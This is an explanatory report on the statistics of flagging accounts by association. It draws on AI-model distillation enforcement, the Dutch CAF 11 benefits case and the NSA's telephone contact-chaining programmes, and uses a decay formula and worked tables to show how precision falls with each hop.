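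Suppose a network has 5,000 customers, and one of them, a laboratory doing distillation, sends 80% of the requests. Most of the traffic would be distillation, but a customer picked at random would have a one in 5,000 chance of being the laboratory. If the operator spread everyone's requests across all its accounts, nearly every account would contain distillation requests, and nearly every customer would have shared an account with the laboratory. Anthropic didn't publish the real proportions.

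The unrelated customers may have broken other rules, for instance by using Claude from a country where it isn't available. Some may have found a cheap reseller and assumed it was legitimate. They lose access when the accounts close, which is hard to avoid because they had no valid account of their own. The provider would need evidence about a customer's own requests to go further and treat that customer as a suspected distiller, for example by flagging a personal account they later open from the same home address.

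Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If an indicator is a proxy's network address, some of the recipient's own legitimate customers may also connect through it.

A larger accusation followed in a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, which Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which again is not remarkable for one user. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

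Freifeld doesn't describe the evidence that connected the accounts to Alibaba, and "affiliated" could mean anything from an employee to an outside contractor. Alibaba also rents servers to other businesses, so a network address registered to it could belong to one of its customers. Evidence like the staff metadata in the February cases would establish the link much more firmly. Alibaba was also fighting a flag by association from the US government. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing its AI* (2026) reported that it had sued the Pentagon that week to get off a list of firms allegedly linked to the Chinese military.

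### CAF 11: families who used the same agency

In the distillation cases, Anthropic could at least examine the requests from each account. In the Dutch CAF 11 case, officials acted against hundreds of families before looking at most of their files.

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents. Many of them find a childminder through an agency, which also handles the contracts and payments. A tax authority team set up to catch intermediaries who organise fraud began to suspect one such agency. In July 2014 the authority's benefits department decided to stop payments to the agency's clients from 1 September. It asked them for evidence that they were entitled to the money, but it had made the decision before seeing any.

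*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), an investigation for the National Ombudsman, found that the earlier checks had covered only 20 to 30 individual files. It used the agency's own count of 232 affected families. *Omzien in verwondering* (Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, 2019), a later report by a government advisory committee, gave higher numbers. It found that the department investigated 302 parents and 790 yearly allowances from 2012 to 2014, and stopped the current payments of 244 parents without assessing them individually. The totals differ mainly because some include everyone under investigation and others only those whose payments stopped.

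The suspicion had some basis, because inspectors who visited childminders found that contracts were missing and timesheets didn't match the bills. Some timesheets listed hours for 29 February in a year that wasn't a leap year. If the agency had organised the false paperwork, many of its clients' claims could have been wrong, so checking more files was reasonable. But a parent might know nothing about the agency's records, and some parents may not have chosen the agency, which had recently taken over childminders from other firms.

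Officials guessed the number of fraudulent families. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report, they described their treatment of such groups as "80% wrong, 20% good" but had no figures to support this. A random sample would have provided figures, but it would have had to be larger than the one they had. If they had picked ten files at random and found fraud in eight, the true share of fraudulent files could still have been from about 44% to 97%.

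In at least one investigation, the team carefully selected the people it would visit instead of sampling at random. According to an internal report quoted by the junior minister responsible (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2019), the team suspected that everything at an unnamed agency was fake but needed a few concrete cases to justify stopping about 130 families' payments. Cases chosen this way can show that some fraud exists, but not how common it is.

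The reviews that followed were biased as well. When an official found nothing wrong with a family's file, a senior colleague checked it again, according to the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen. When the official did find something wrong, nobody checked that conclusion as carefully. Officials also didn't ask parents for missing documents, because they feared parents would forge them. Anyone who measured the precision of the link from these decisions would have got much too high a figure.

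Stopping the payments also created new evidence against the families. Parents had to pay their childcare bills in full to qualify for the benefit, and many couldn't do so without it. Their lawyer told the Ombudsman's investigators that officials asked for proof of payment for the months after the benefit had stopped, and often rejected parents' objections because that proof was missing. An AI provider could make the same mistake by suspending someone wrongly and then treating the new account they open as proof of evasion.

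Even so, many families won. They filed 390 objections, and by November 2016 the department had decided 344 and upheld 51% of those, or about 175, as van den Berg and colleagues report. That many successes is hard to reconcile with the 80% assumption. If only a fifth of the 232 families had been in the right, those 46 families would have had to win nearly four objections each, although the investigation covered only three years. The 51% doesn't measure how many families were innocent, because a family could object to decisions about several years, and an honest claim could fail over a missing document.

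The investigation did not support the seed flag either. The Tweede Kamer found that, after consulting prosecutors, investigators had concluded there was no fraud at the agency itself. In 2019 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën accepted the advisory committee's finding that a few cases involved serious irregularities but the department had wrongly penalised most of the parents.

Even if the 80% figure had been correct, stopping payments to 244 parents would have affected about 49 who were entitled to them. Senior officials knew the method had this effect. In 2015 they made a note to discuss the consequences for the innocent 20% with their political superiors. The Tweede Kamer found that the note stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of the outcome.

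## How confidence falls over successive links

To measure a link, a provider starts from accounts it has confirmed as violators, but in everyday enforcement it often starts from a flag that may be wrong, and it may follow several links in a row. A short formula gives the confidence left after each link.

### Deriving the formula

Every item is either in violation or innocent. Call *a* the chance that an item linked to a violator is itself in violation, and *b* the chance that an item linked to an innocent one is in violation. The provider doesn't know which kind of item it is starting from. It knows only the chance, q, that the item is in violation, so it has to weigh both cases:

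chance for the linked item = a × q + b × (1 − q) = b + (a − b) × q

The difference a − b is the *link strength*, written λ (lambda). At λ = 0, the linked item is equally likely to be in violation whether its neighbour is a violator or innocent, so the link provides no evidence. At λ = 1, the two items always have the same status.

The base rate p determines *b*. If the provider started from an account picked at random, following a link should bring it to another ordinary account, with the same chance p of being in violation. That requires p = b + λ × p, so b = p × (1 − λ). Putting this into the first equation gives:

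chance for the linked item = p + λ × (q − p)

The amount by which an item's risk exceeds the base rate therefore shrinks by the factor λ at each hop. If the seed flag has precision s, the excess is s − p at the start, (s − p) × λ after one hop and (s − p) × λ² after two. At hop k:

chance of violation = p + (s − p) × λ^k

The formula assumes that only one path leads to the item, that every link on the path is equally strong, and that an item's status depends only on the item just before it. A sequence with this last property is a Markov chain.

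The measurements in the previous section can be converted to link strengths. A confirmed violator has s = 100%, so the share of linked accounts in violation is p + (1 − p) × λ. For the five-person payment card that share was 75%, so λ is about 0.75. For the proxy with 2,000 accounts it was just under 2%, so λ is about 0.01. When a path mixes different links, the provider multiplies their strengths instead of raising one of them to a power. If the seed flag has 90% precision, an account reached through the card and then the proxy has a less than 2% chance of being in violation, barely above the base rate.

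Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, worked out a more general version of this reasoning for the US Army. Their analyst reasons from reports of enemy activity to the posture of the enemy's forces, then to warning signs, and finally to what the enemy is likely to do. Each stage may have more than two possibilities and has its own table of probabilities, and the analyst multiplies the tables to carry the evidence through to the conclusion. They assumed that each stage depends only on its neighbour. They noted that confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. Similarly, an account flagged by association can never be more suspect than the seed, because even a perfect link, with λ = 1, only passes on the seed's precision.

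### Three hops from one flag

Suppose a provider with several million accounts has a 1% base rate of violations, a seed flag with 90% precision and links with a strength of 0.5. An account linked to a real violator then has a 50.5% chance of being a violator, and an account linked to an innocent one has a 0.5% chance. Each account has 20 contacts that the provider has not reached before. The provider follows links outward from the seed for three steps and collects the accounts it reaches, a method telephone investigators call contact chaining.

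| Hop | Accounts reached | Chance of violation | Violators | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45.5% | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 400 | 23.3% | 93 | 307 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.1% | 970 | 7,030 |
| Total | 8,420 | 12.7% | 1,072 | 7,348 |

The provider would flag about 7,350 innocent accounts because of one flag that was probably right. Hop three contains 95% of the accounts and nearly all of the innocent ones, so the precision of the whole search is close to that of its last hop.

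The number of flagged accounts grows twentyfold at each hop, but the number of violators among them grows only about tenfold. The provider therefore flags 1.2 innocent accounts for each violator at the first hop, 3.3 at the second and more than 7 at the third. A team that counted only the violators it caught would find 9 at the first hop, 93 at the second and 970 at the third, and might wrongly conclude that the search improves as it goes on.

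If the provider kept following links, the chance of violation would be 6.6% at hop four and 3.8% at hop five. This chance never quite falls to the base rate, so an account five hops from a violator is still more likely than average to be in violation. That is a poor reason to flag it, since more than 96% of such accounts would be innocent.

### Seed precision and link strength

A provider with limited time could improve either the seed flags or the links. The table shows the chance of violation at each hop when one of them changes.

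| Seed precision | Link strength | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 45.5% | 23.3% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 50.5% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| 48% | 0.5 | 24.5% | 12.8% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 54.4% | 33.0% | 20.2% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 72.2% | 58.0% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Making the seed flag perfect adds five percentage points of confidence at hop one but only just over one point at hop three. Raising the link strength from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about nine points at hop one and eight at hop three.

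A change in the link strength, λ, has a larger proportional effect at each successive hop, because the provider applies λ at every hop but the seed's precision only once. Cutting λ by 10% lowers an account's excess over the base rate by 10% at hop one, 19% at hop two and 27% at hop three. If the seed's own excess is cut by 10% instead, the excess of every later account falls by 10%, regardless of distance.

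At one hop, the seed's precision still matters as much as the link's in proportional terms, and many real seeds are far below 90%. The table's third row uses the 48% seed precision from this report's first example, and more than three-quarters of the accounts at hop one are innocent. Even perfect links could not bring that chain's precision above 48%.

If the seed has 90% precision, an account reached from it is more likely than not to be in violation only if each link has a strength of at least 0.55 at one hop, 0.74 at two and 0.82 at three. Card links like those in the invented example would be strong enough for two hops but too weak for three.

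### Treating a suspicion as a fact

These figures assume that the provider tracks its uncertainty at each link. The most common mistake is to flag an account by association and then treat that flag as certain when following the next link.

In the running example, the provider knows that 50.5% of the accounts linked to a real violator are themselves in violation. If it treats the seed as a proven violator, it will estimate each contact's chance of being in violation at 50.5%, which is only slightly too high. If it then flags the contacts and treats each of them as a proven violator too, it will use 50.5% again at hop two, where the true figure is 23.3%, and at hop three, where it is 12.1%. It will expect about 4,250 violators among the 8,420 accounts it flags over the three hops, but only 1,072 of those accounts are in violation.

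A provider can make this mistake without anyone deciding to follow three links. Suppose a program runs every night and flags each account that shares a card or an address with a flagged account. The rule covers one hop, and the engineer who wrote it may have tested it carefully at that distance. But on Tuesday the program also flags accounts linked to the ones it flagged on Monday, and by Wednesday it has reached hop three. This can happen if the database records only whether an account is flagged.

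To prevent this, the provider could let the program start only from seed flags. It could also record each association flag's original seed, number of hops and current estimate, so that anyone who uses the flag later starts from 23% rather than treating the flag as certain.

Another solution is to make the assumption true by investigating each account's own conduct before following its links. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes. They examine the 20 accounts at hop one and follow links only from the nine or so that are in violation. Those links lead to 182 accounts at hop two, 92 of them in violation, and then to about 1,840 at hop three, 928 of them in violation. The provider finds 1,029 violators, only 43 fewer than before, and reaches about 1,010 innocent accounts instead of 7,350. In practice, reviewers would make some mistakes, but the roughly 200 reviews at the first two hops would still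 spare thousands of innocent people.

### Experiments on multistage inference

By the early 1970s, psychologists were studying how people reason through several uncertain steps. They called this multistage, hierarchical or cascaded inference. Schum (1973), introducing several journal articles on the subject, described each event as a link in an often long chain from what people can observe to what they want to know.

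In the same issue, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examined one explanation for the errors people make, which is that they follow a *best-guess strategy*. They settle on the most likely answer at each stage and largely ignore the others when moving to the next. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) distinguished this from a cruder "as if" strategy, in which a person treats an unreliable report as perfectly reliable.

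Either strategy would produce the mistake in the running example. Someone who goes by the more likely possibility would accept a 50.5% chance because it is just over half, move on, arrive at 50.5% again, and never find a reason to stop.

Johnson and Halpin tested the effect of extra stages on 18 enlisted soldiers, who worked through a booklet of 24 problems. In each problem, the soldiers estimated what type of army division they were facing from information about the division itself, one of its battalions, or a company within a battalion. The booklet gave the probabilities that connected each level to the next. The further the information was from the division, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates became relative to the correct calculation. The soldiers took account of how informative each stage was, but they underestimated how much a chain of stages weakens the evidence.

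*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), a review of research from the period, reported that studies of cascaded inference had consistently found people's judgements too extreme. Researchers had traced this error to the best-guess strategy. Many single-stage experiments had found the opposite error, with people drawing too little from the evidence.

Johnson's own results were less uniform. He gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of known reliability and asked for the odds on two possible explanations. Their odds were generally too cautious, but they didn't lower them enough as the sources became less reliable, and with the least reliable sources they were generally overconfident. This is worrying for association flags because a flag several hops away is an unreliable source.

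Johnson concluded that the soldiers had judged each report as if it were true and then scaled the result down by the source's reliability. That method works reasonably well for weak evidence but badly for strong evidence. Suppose 99% of violators and 1% of innocent people show a certain sign, a ratio of 99, and a source reports whether the sign is present but is wrong 10% of the time. Scaling 99 by 0.9 gives about 89, but the correct ratio is about 8, because the source will report the sign for nearly 11% of innocent people when only 1% show it. A very strong link, such as a matching bank account, could mislead a provider in the same way if the flag on the linked user is doubtful.

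More recent experiments support the best-guess explanation. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) illustrates it with a furry animal seen from a distance, which has a 70% chance of being a rabbit and a 30% chance of being a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that the animal will hop is about 57%. Someone who treats the animal as certainly a rabbit will answer 80%.

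To test whether people reason like this, the researchers told online participants about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and crayfish. Either a single species of snail or a combination of two species could have caused this. In the second experiment, participants who thought the single species at least as likely as the combination gave it a 66% chance on average. They then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria. Their answers depended on how often the single species led to bacteria. When the researchers varied how often the combination did, the average answer hardly changed (60% and 59%), even though these participants had just given the combination a chance of about one in three.

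The error shrank when the researchers stated every probability as a number. In that version, making bacteria more likely under the less likely cause raised the average estimate by about 14 points, but the stated probabilities imply an increase of 21. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reported the same tendency to treat uncertain information as true or false across eight studies, some of them from the earlier paper.

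These tasks were small or artificial, and none of the participants was deciding whether to close an account. But experience in a serious job doesn't appear to remove overconfidence in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partner countries, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. It examined their estimates of uncertainty in general, not their reasoning along chains.

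### Cascaded evidence in court

Courts also have to reason along chains. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) gives the example of a witness who says that the defendant's car was at the scene of a crime. The court has to decide whether the witness is right about the car, whether the car's presence means that the defendant was there, and whether being there means that the defendant committed the crime. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the testimony supports guilt across all three steps, just as it measures how much a single link adds.

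Schum and Martin found that a weak link does the same damage anywhere in the chain if each event depends only on the next one. The decay formula gives the same result, because the order in which a provider multiplies link strengths doesn't change the answer for the final account. The order does affect the people in between. If the payment card comes first and the proxy second, the provider reaches four people at hop one, each with about a 68% chance of being in violation. If the proxy comes first, the provider reaches 1,999 people at hop one, each with a chance of less than 2%.

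If A is evidence for B, and B is evidence for C, A may still not be evidence for C. The inference holds when each event depends only on its neighbour, but it can fail when an event also depends on something further along the chain.

Stolen cards show how this could happen to a provider. Suppose three-quarters of the accounts that share a card with a violator belong to accomplices, and the rest belong to people whose cards the violator stole. Suppose also that sharing a home address is usually a fairly good sign, with a strength of 0.5. The formula then gives about a 38% chance of violation for someone who lives with a person who shares a card with a confirmed violator. But accomplices who open accounts in false names may give addresses where nobody else has an account. The home-address link would then lead only to the families of theft victims, so the two links together would not be evidence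 of a violation, even though each is good evidence on average.

Schum and Martin also found in experiments that people who had to combine a lot of such evidence in their heads sometimes counted the same information twice or treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed. These inconsistencies disappeared when the researchers asked about the fine logical details of the same evidence. This suggests that a reviewer should judge one link at a time and leave the multiplication to a computer.

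Johnson and Halpin had tried a similar division of labour with more than 20 intelligence officers, who read 50 messages about an enemy unit. Officers with a computer model of the stages identified the enemy's plan earlier and gave it a higher probability than officers who worked unaided. But Johnson and Halpin had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate stages, and they cautioned that this might have biased the comparison. Officers using a model with badly measured link strengths could just as easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

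Asking about one step at a time may not be enough either. *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* (2020) found that many people turned a probability into a yes or no even when the problem gave them the figure and they had no earlier step to calculate.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that all links are equally strong is the one most likely to be wrong, because violators cluster. Members of an organised group share cards, devices and addresses mainly with one another, so a path that starts inside the group tends to stay there.

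Suppose half of a provider's seeds belong to such groups, where λ is 0.9, and the other half have ordinary contacts, where λ is 0.1. The average λ is still 0.5, and the average chance at hop one is still 45.5%. At hop three, though, the chance is 66% inside the groups and 1.1% elsewhere, which averages to about 33%. The formula gives 12.1% for a uniform λ of 0.5.

A provider that relied on the average λ would stop following links too early in the groups and follow them much too far for everyone else. It could not detect this from measurements at one hop, so it should also investigate a random sample of accounts at hops two and three.

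Reviewers can use the same samples to test whether an account's status depends only on the account before it. They could check the accounts at hop two that the provider reached through an account since cleared. The formula gives each of these only a 0.5% chance of being in violation. If 10% turned out to be in violation, the seed would provide information about them that the middle account doesn't. This might happen if the middle account belongs to an innocent bookkeeper who pays a criminal group's bills.

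Hubs have the opposite effect to clusters, lowering λ where the number of contacts is largest. In the running example, suppose one of the 20 accounts at hop one connects to the 2,000-account proxy instead of to 20 ordinary contacts. Hop two then contains 2,379 accounts instead of 400, and its precision falls from 23% to about 5%.

Chains reach hubs more often than random sampling would, because an item with 100 links can be reached in ten times as many ways as an item with ten. A link strength measured on typical accounts will therefore tend to be too high for the accounts a chain reaches. The base rate can also shift. If people who share cards break the rules more often than people who don't, confidence will fall towards their rate rather than the rate for the whole service. When several paths lead to the same account, the formula is not enough, because the provider also has to work out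 whether the paths are independent.

Even when the formula is right on average, its errors are clustered by seed. The 1,072 violators in the running example are an average over many seeds. About 1,183 of the 8,420 accounts are in violation if the seed is right, but only about 73 are if it is wrong, which is fewer than the 84 that the provider would find by picking 8,420 accounts at random. A provider that followed ten such seeds would typically get nine searches with a precision of 14% and one with a precision below 1%.

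Each account at hop one leads to 420 others at hops two and three. About 27% of those 420 are in violation if the hop-one account is, but fewer than 1% are if it is innocent. A single mistaken card match can therefore make nearly every later flag in its branch wrong without affecting the other branches.

Shared errors are hardest to notice when the accounts in a branch resemble one another. Suppose a classifier mistakes security testing for an attack and flags an employee of a testing firm. The provider follows the link to the employee's colleagues and runs the same classifier on their requests, which flags them too because they do the same work. Each new flag seems to confirm the first, and if the provider calculates λ from these flags, the link between colleagues will seem almost perfectly reliable. The firm may have no violators, but only independent evidence, such as the clients' written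 permission, would show this.

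## How many links to follow: the US telephone records programmes

Each extra hop brings in many more accounts and gives less reason to suspect any one of them, so a provider has to decide where to stop. The best-documented attempts to set a limit come from US counter-terrorism. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected records of most Americans' telephone calls and used them to trace suspects' contacts. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The official reviews that followed describe how far the agency could follow links and what it found.

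### How the NSA traced contacts

The first programme operated under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, ordered certain telephone companies to send the NSA their new call records every day. A record showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said or who owned the numbers. The main public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures.

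An analyst began with a single phone number, which the NSA called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's orders. This is a low standard. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) notes that New York police used the same standard to stop and frisk people, and that most of the seeds the NSA used from 2006 to 2009 did not meet it.

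A properly approved seed could still depend on links. In the board's example, one intelligence report indicates that a person has emailed a known suspect to further a terrorist plot, and another gives a telephone number that the person is believed to use. The emails are evidence of conduct, but the number could belong to someone else, in which case the analyst starts following calls from the wrong telephone.

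The NSA's software returned every number that had been in contact with the seed. The analyst could then look at those numbers' contacts, and at the contacts of those contacts, but the software blocked a fourth hop. The agency kept records for up to five years, and according to Mutchler, a single call in that time appears to have been enough to make a hop.

In 2012 the court approved an automated version of the search process. The database periodically searched three hops out from every approved seed and copied the results into a repository called the corporate store. Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using numbers that nobody suspected, and combine its records with other data. The suspicion standard applied to the original seed but not to later searches of the numbers it led to. The court's orders did not require an audit trail for searches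 of the store, although other NSA rules may have required one.

The NSA passed on only a tiny part of the records it could see. From May 2006 to May 2009, it sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers, roughly ten per report.

### How many people a hop limit reaches

The board illustrated a search's reach by assuming that every number has 75 new contacts. A seed then leads to 75 numbers at one hop, 5,625 at two and over 420,000 at three. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, so the corporate store could have held records involving more than 120 million numbers. That total assumes that the searches never overlap, which is unrealistic for suspects who know one another.

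President Obama announced in January 2014 that he would limit searches to two hops. In the board's illustration, this would remove about 99% of the numbers within reach. The limit probably made little difference to analysts, because a presidential review group had found that the NSA made a third hop in only "a very few instances", according to the US broadcaster PBS. The group estimated that a two-hop search would cover 10,000 numbers, assuming 100 contacts each.

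Multiplying averages like this can badly underestimate the reach, because it leaves out hubs. Mutchler and a colleague collected call records from several hundred volunteers, only two of whom had ever telephoned each other. They expected most of the volunteers to be unconnected, but more than 90% were connected through other numbers. T-Mobile's voicemail system alone linked 17.5% of them.

T-Mobile had over 45 million US subscribers at the time. If a suspect checked T-Mobile voicemail, a two-hop search could reach every other customer who had done the same, which might be thousands of times as many people as the 5,625 in the board's illustration. Skype had a similar effect because it placed its users' calls from a small set of shared numbers, and so did Google's calls to verify accounts. Telemarketers also linked the people they called, who had done nothing to create the connection.

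The NSA's technical staff could remove high-volume numbers, or hubs, before analysts searched the records. Mutchler found nothing in the court's published opinions that required them to. Mutchler later told Hines, in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy*, that hubs make hop limits "mostly useless". Cutting the limit from three hops to two does not protect people who share a voicemail system with a suspect, because they are only two hops away. A provider should therefore deal with hubs before it chooses a number of hops.

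Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell made the fullest measurement in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), using records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from 823 volunteers. They concluded that until 2013 the NSA probably had legal authority to see the records of most of the US population. They estimated that under the later rules one seed would give access to the records of about 25,000 subscribers. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016), this lower figure assumes that the NSA keeps records for a shorter time and removes national hubs. Both results are rough because the volunteers were not a representative sample. The results describe what the rules allowed analysts to see, not what they looked at.

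Even without national hubs, the estimate is two and a half times the review group's 10,000. One likely reason is that chains tend to reach well-connected people. If half the population has 20 contacts and the other half has 180, the average is 100, but nine out of ten contacts belong to the second group. A contact therefore has 164 contacts on average, and two hops reach 16,400 people instead of 10,000. Shared contacts reduce the total, but a provider that plans its reviews around the average account could still face far more work than it expected.

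Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time period could further reduce the number of people included. The oversight board, as quoted by the blog emptywheel, had recommended fewer hops and keeping records for three years instead of five. An AI provider could likewise ignore old links, which would spare many innocent people. Two accounts that used the same network address four years apart, for example, probably have little to do with each other.

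### The programme under the USA Freedom Act

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system under the USA Freedom Act. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) explains that the government could now obtain call records from the telephone companies only under a court order and within strict limits. The NSA sent the companies an approved number and received the records of its calls. It could then send them the numbers in those records and receive a second set of records.

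The collection was still very large. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government obtained 94 court orders covering 93 targets from 2016 to 2018, and the NSA received more than 1.1 billion records. FCW, a news site about government technology, reported that the NSA received over 434 million records from 11 targets in 2018 alone, or about 39 million per target.

The figure of 39 million per target counts call records, not people. Every call creates a record, and the total includes duplicates. If each phone number had 5,000 records, for instance, 39 million records would cover about 8,000 numbers, which is plausible for two hops.

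In four years the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports that drew on these records. It told the board that this number was extremely low, and that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a programme of similar length and cost. The FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States, checked how much of the information was new.

| What the FBI found | Reports |
|---|---|
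| Information already in its files | 11 |
| Information it also obtained through other legal means | 2 |
| New information, which led it to vet one person and take no further action | 1 |
| New information, which led it to open an investigation | 1 |

The FBI reviewed the contents of the programme's reports and found only one that led to an investigation. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, calls it the programme's single significant investigation. The number of reports is a crude measure, because one that stopped an attack would be worth more than thousands that did not. Faults in the data may also have made the programme's output worse, since the NSA knew about them and was reluctant to rely on the records alone.

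The useful information in that report included first-hop contacts and material the NSA had collected under another law. The FBI can get an individual suspect's first-hop records by other means, such as a grand jury subpoena. The public evidence therefore gives little support for the second hop, which made the programme so large.

### When the first hop was wrong

The system depended on accurate records from the companies. If a company returned a number that the target had never called, the NSA would send that number back to the companies as if it belonged to a real contact, and receive a stranger's call records. The NSA had no authority to collect those records, because the stranger was not linked to the target.

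Errors multiply at each hop, as contacts do. If one of 75 phone numbers at the first hop is wrong and each leads to 75 more, 75 of the 5,625 numbers at the second hop will be there by mistake. The proportion of errors stays the same, but there are 75 times as many. If the wrong number is a hub, the proportion rises too.

Greg Nojeim, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told FCW that one bad record at the first hop could produce a huge number at the second, and that the NSA had collected them all illegally.

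In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had begun to delete every call record it had obtained under the Act since 2015, saying it could not feasibly separate the records it was entitled to from the others. The mistake therefore led it to delete valid records too. If it had been able to trace each second-hop record back to a wrong first-hop number, it could have deleted only the affected branches.

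The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, but it expired in March 2020.

### Leads and ruling people out

Defenders of contact chaining argue that it only produces leads. In their view, an analyst who finds a number two hops from a suspect hasn't accused anyone, and further checks will remove the innocent. The National Academies' *Use Cases and Use Case Categories*, part of a study of how US intelligence agencies use communications data, describes this process, in which analysts rule out many contacts as having no intelligence value, such as a car mechanic or an automated weather report.

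The study also gives a hypothetical example of how chaining could help. An analyst looks up the recent calls of a Somali pirate, A, and then those of B, another target who often talks to A. Three people have been in contact with both. One of them, C, is also in contact with other known pirates and may connect two parts of the network. C is a good lead because several links point to C, not simply because C is close to a suspect.

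A better reason to go as far as two hops is to find a suspect's new telephone. If the suspect never calls the old number from the new one, the two have no direct link. But the new telephone will probably call many of the same people, so it will be two hops from the old one. Analysts can look only for numbers that share many of the old telephone's contacts, instead of examining everyone at that distance. A friend of the suspect might also match, so they still need to find out who uses the number.

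The third use is sorting a list of numbers quickly after an attack. Call records from before the attack are valuable for this because collection that began only afterwards would miss the suspect's earlier contacts.

The examples show why agencies want the technique, but the results were weak. In 2014 the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the Section 215 programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Under the later programme, the NSA wrote 15 reports, three of them after attacks in Ohio and Florida. According to the FBI's review, only two of the 15 provided any new information.

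The FBI vetted one person because of a report from the programme, ruled them out and took no further action. This may have spared the person a longer investigation, but the report also prompted the vetting, so it is hard to count the outcome as a benefit of chaining.

An absence of calls can also help clear someone, but only if the records are fairly complete. The NSA told the board that telephone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network, because people also communicate in other ways. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a suspect's neighbour is an accomplice, and they find no calls between the two. If half the accomplices use a messaging app instead, and innocent neighbours almost never telephone the suspect, the chance falls only to about 5%.

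The argument that leads are harmless also depends on someone checking them and discarding the ones that come to nothing. The corporate store instead kept the records of everyone within three hops, whether or not an analyst had looked at them, and made them available for other searches. An AI provider would do something similar if it stored every linked account as "associated with abuse" and let other teams use the label.

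### When to stop

A provider can set its own limit by comparing the work a hop requires with the violations it expects to find. In the previous section's example, a single seed flag with 90% precision leads to 20 new contacts per account, and 1% of all accounts are in violation. Suppose a reviewer needs one hour to check an account properly.

| Hop | Accounts to review | Violators expected | Hours per violator |
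|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 93 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 970 | 8.2 |

If the provider thinks finding a violator is worth up to five hours of work, it should review two hops and stop. In general, a hop is worth reviewing if its expected precision is at least *t*, the time it takes to review one account divided by the most time the provider would spend to find one violator. Here *t* is one hour divided by five hours, or 20%.

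The decay formula, precision = p + (s − p) × λ^k, then gives the furthest hop worth reviewing. Setting the precision at hop k equal to *t* and solving for k gives:

maximum k = log((s − p) / (t − p)) / log(1 / λ)

With a base rate (p) of 1%, a seed precision (s) of 90%, a link strength (λ) of 0.5 and a *t* of 20%, the formula gives 2.2 hops, which the provider rounds down to two. With a link strength of 0.2, it gives just under one, so the provider should not follow any links. The formula works only if *t* is above the base rate, because otherwise even accounts picked at random would be worth reviewing.

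The comparison has to use the next hop's own precision, not the average for the whole search. If the provider were willing to spend up to eight hours per violator, the third hop would exceed that limit at 8.2 hours. The average over all three hops would still look acceptable, at just under 7.9 hours, because the first two hops take less time per violator.

Reviews also harm innocent users, whose private conversations a stranger may read. If the provider treats the harm from each unnecessary review as equivalent to another hour of work, the required precision rises to (1 + 1) / (5 + 1), or 33%, and the provider should stop after the first hop. This threshold applies only to reviewing an account, and suspending one requires stronger evidence.

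*Tracing and testing multiple generations of contacts to COVID-19 cases* used a simpler rule, which was to stop adding hops when the next one would increase the benefit by less than 10%. This usually happened within three hops. The rule wouldn't work in the running example because each hop finds about ten times as many violators as the one before, so the provider would keep going until it had reviewed nearly everyone.

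Terrorists are so rare that the hours needed to find one rise much faster. Suppose half of the NSA's seed numbers belong to terrorists, and each terrorist's 75 new contacts include one other terrorist. Suppose also that one person in a million is a terrorist, and that an analyst takes ten minutes to check a number. Finding one terrorist would take about 25 hours at the first hop, about a working year at the second and about 40 working years at the third. Numbers at the third hop would be only about twice as likely to belong to a terrorist as numbers picked at random.

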